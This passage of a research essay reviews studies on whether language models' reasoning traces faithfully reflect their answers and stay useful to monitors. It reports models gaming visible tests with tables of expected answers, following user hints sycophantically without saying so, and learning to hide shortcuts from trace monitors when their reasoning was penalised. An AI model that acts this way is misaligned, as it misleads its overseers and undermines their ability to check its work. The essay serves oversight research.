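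Such examples would reward a model for using the traces. Suppose a dataset contains one question twice, with one trace that supports a forecast of 70% and another that supports 85%. A model that ignores the traces can do no better than give each forecast a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per forecast. A model that uses them can bring the loss close to zero. But if the last line of a trace already gives the forecast, such as "= 0.85", the model only has to copy it and can ignore the earlier steps.

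Rahman and colleagues found that answers were more consistent with the reasoning traces after trace training, but reasoning steps can support an answer without having caused it. Outcome training doesn't ensure that the reasoning causes the answer either, since it gives equal credit to every token that accompanied a good forecast. Directly rewarding a model for basing its answer on its reasoning is also difficult, and the attempt in *Why2Speak* failed.

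### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat the problem as one of routes. Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the trace, or it can bypass the trace. They require three properties of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: a reader could work out the answer from the trace. The measure is the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains after a second model reads the trace C. If that model gives "buy" a probability of 90% and "sell" 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if it can't tell.
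- Completeness: once a reader has the trace, the prompt P adds nothing about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the trace violates this.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

To measure the last two, the researchers block one route at a time. Suppose a trading model normally answers "buy" with probability 90%. That probability falls to 60% when the answer can't draw directly on the prompt, but only to 88% when it can't draw on the trace. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p / q), compares the normal probabilities p with the altered ones q. It is 0.226 with the direct route from the prompt blocked and 0.002 with the route from the trace blocked, so this model's answer relies directly on the prompt and hardly at all on its reasoning.

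A second set of measures uses gradients to calculate how much a tiny change in each token's internal representation would affect the loss on the answer. The prompt's share of the total effect indicates how much the answer bypasses the trace, and the trace's share indicates how much the answer depends on it.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. They used four frontier models to judge how often the traces acknowledged the hint, and the rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but the KL measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. This is a weak check, because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. The gradient measures also add up over tokens, so a longer trace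 could get a larger share just because of its length.

### Making the model learn through the trace

Jia and colleagues then changed only how GRPO updates the model's weights. The model still writes its own traces and gets the usual reward for its answer.

| Method | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't draw directly on prompt tokens |
| Gradient mask | They can, but training doesn't strengthen that connection |
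| CoT gradient | The weights learn only from the calculations at trace tokens |
| FACT | The model learns under a small disturbance to its representation of the prompt, in a direction chosen to do the most damage |

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learned arithmetic from problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly copied wrong guesses, and its traces seldom mentioned them. All four methods made mentions much more common. This count overstates mentions because it includes any trace that contains the guessed number, and when the guess is right, a trace that correctly solves the problem will contain that number anyway.

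The researchers therefore changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt came to have more influence than the trace. With the CoT gradient and the two masks, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. Overall accuracy mostly stayed near 75%, the score a model would get by always copying the guess, but the CoT gradient model solved clearly more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

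The second experiment rewarded Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters for repairing faulty programs to pass a set of visible tests. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass almost all of them, partly by writing a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. It passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the table. After training with the CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, they revealed it much more often, but the gradient mask didn't help.

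In the example printed in the paper, the prose in the three more open traces still describes ordinary debugging, and the table appears in the draft code below it. A reader would catch the shortcut only by checking the code.

The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. The CoT gradient model was as accurate as the ordinary model on problems without hints, and followed wrong hints about as often. The ordinary model's traces acknowledged the hints less and less as training went on. With the CoT gradient, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. The experiment left out the two masks because they needed too much computation.

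In the experiments, these methods reduced accuracy little or not at all. They made shortcuts easier to see but did not stop the models from taking them.

### A hidden reason can pass through the trace

A forecasting trace can have all three properties and still omit a factor that influenced the forecast. In the example of the bill, the sponsor's party could influence the 80% chance of clearing committee without appearing in the trace. A reader could still work out the forecast from the trace, the prompt would add nothing more, and changing the 80% would change the forecast.

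Any trace that ends with its forecast will also be sufficient and complete, whatever comes before it. The measures can show that a forecast depends on the trace, but finding the reasons for the forecast requires a different test.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a reasoning trace if a reader could use it to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. In the main version, the original question contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question leaves it out.

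1. The model answers both questions.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with its trace and answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence. The researchers keep a rewritten trace only if the simulator now predicts correctly, and allow ten attempts.
4. Training makes the traces that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

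A trace also fails if it attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

In one prompt, the user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut her husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that it would otherwise say yes but would adjust its response to agree with the user, and again answered no. Its behaviour was still just as sycophantic, but its explanation was now accurate.

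The table shows how well the simulator detected hints in general-knowledge questions. The score is √(a × b), where a is the share of hint-driven answers it correctly identified and b is the share of other answers it correctly identified as not hint-driven.

| Model and hints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, hints in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, hints against an answer | 53% | 57% |
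| Qwen3-235B, hints not used in training | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, hints not used in training | 35% | 61% |

The improvement carried over to new hints that favoured an answer, but hardly at all to hints against one. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, where much of the evidence is a reason for doubt.

Hase and Potts also tried ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces. Accuracy did not rise on general-knowledge questions. They also found no transfer between training on hints and training on these variations, so a developer would probably need to train on the particular influences that matter.

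Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on new hints (81% against about 67%). Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed it.

The rewritten traces are after-the-fact, since the model already has its answer when it writes them. They are safer than STaR's rationalizations because the researchers ran the model with and without the hint, so they know whether the hint changed the answer. Researchers can't run the same check on an expert's notes, because an expert who has seen the market price can't decide again as if they hadn't.

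This kind of training could suit fields where outcomes are scarce, because the reward depends on the model's own behaviour. A developer could change the market price in a prompt and immediately check whether a reader could have predicted the new forecast from the trace. The training might make the explanations more accurate without changing the accuracy of the forecasts. Hase and Potts used only questions with two options, so a version for forecasts would have to score how far the reader's prediction was from the model's new probability.

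### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a more general reward that requires no planted hints. It is the mutual information between the trace Z and the output O for a given question X:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

A new reward is based on how much reading the reasoning trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Researchers tested it on three models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads traces to detect bad behaviour. One model had been trained in a way that shortened its traces, and another had been trained against a monitor. The new reward restored most or all of the traces' lost usefulness to monitors, and the traces also became more faithful.

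An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), explains why this isn't guaranteed. The total information covers both the property that matters, such as whether a trade breaks a risk limit, and everything else in the output. Training can raise the total by adding only information about everything else.

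The formula also fits forecasting poorly. If a model gives 78% every time it sees the same question, H(O | X) is zero and no trace can earn any reward. The model could earn some by varying its forecast from run to run and stating each forecast in the trace. Unless a reward for accuracy outweighed this incentive, the forecasts would get worse.

### Penalising what the model writes

A developer who reads traces may want to penalize bad reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

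During training, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The 61% measures language, not the number of shortcuts the model disclosed. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unacknowledged shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the language of the traces would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse.

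Penalizing a forecasting model for disclosing that it copied the market price could teach it to hide the copying. Suppose that copying raises its average reward by 0.03 compared with working independently, and a grader deducts 0.10 whenever the written reasoning discloses the copying. Disclosed copying then lowers the average reward by 0.07, while undisclosed copying still raises it by 0.03. Undisclosed copying therefore earns the highest reward, although the developer wanted independent work.

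Grading reasoning for quality has the same problem when the grader sees only the text. If the grader rewards traces that weigh evidence on both sides, the model can earn the reward by adding counterarguments without changing its forecast. The reward for reasoning in *Trade-R1* likewise had a much clearer effect on what the models wrote than on how well they traded.

Grading reasoning traces during training isn't always harmful. OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that adding a trace monitor to the reward made programming agents more capable and better behaved when the optimisation was light, but they warned that it risks teaching models to hide their intentions. A developer who grades traces therefore needs a separate measure of behaviour that is kept out of the reward, such as how far the forecast moves when the price in the prompt changes.

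### Pretraining and later stages

The link can also weaken before anyone trains the model on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make that reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the steps, and controlling what the written steps show.

Better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without a trace. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. If a newer model can combine a dozen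 probabilities internally, it no longer needs its trace for that calculation, so faithfulness tests on an older model may not apply to it.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase the second ability. The data finding matters for trace training because developers often use traces that other models wrote. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, although it calls both abilities imperfect proxies. For example, a model that can work without a trace might still use one.

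Other results on the later stages conflict. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model's control over its trace rises with model size but falls quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which summarises Chen, Benton and colleagues' hint tests, reports that outcome training made Claude's traces more faithful at first, but the gains soon levelled off. In Jia and colleagues' runs, ordinary outcome training made models disclose hints less often in their traces. The effect probably depends on whether the training tasks reward the model for using its reasoning steps or for bypassing them.

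### Testing trace training before and after

All of these training experiments used tasks with fixed answers or programming tasks with tests. None measured how training on expert traces about forecasts or trades changes a model's faithfulness, which developers in those fields would need to know.

Hase and Potts come closest, because part of their method is trace training, in which the model learns to reproduce rewritten traces token by token. They measured faithfulness before and after. They also tested an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on traces rewritten to admit a hint's influence. That method improved the detection score by 5 points, compared with 27 for theirs. Trace training can therefore make a model's traces more faithful when the training traces are selected for that purpose. Ordinary expert traces are selected for good judgement or clear writing, and may have no such effect.

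Researchers could test this directly in forecasting at little expense. They could take several hundred questions like the one about the bill, edit the probabilities in the traces and the facts in the prompts, and measure how the forecasts and traces change. They would do this before and after trace training, and again after decision-only training on the same forecasts. Half of the trace-trained models could learn from one trace per question and half from several traces with different forecasts, which would show whether disagreement in the data makes a model use what it writes. The tests don't require known outcomes, so researchers could finish them before any of the bills came to a vote.
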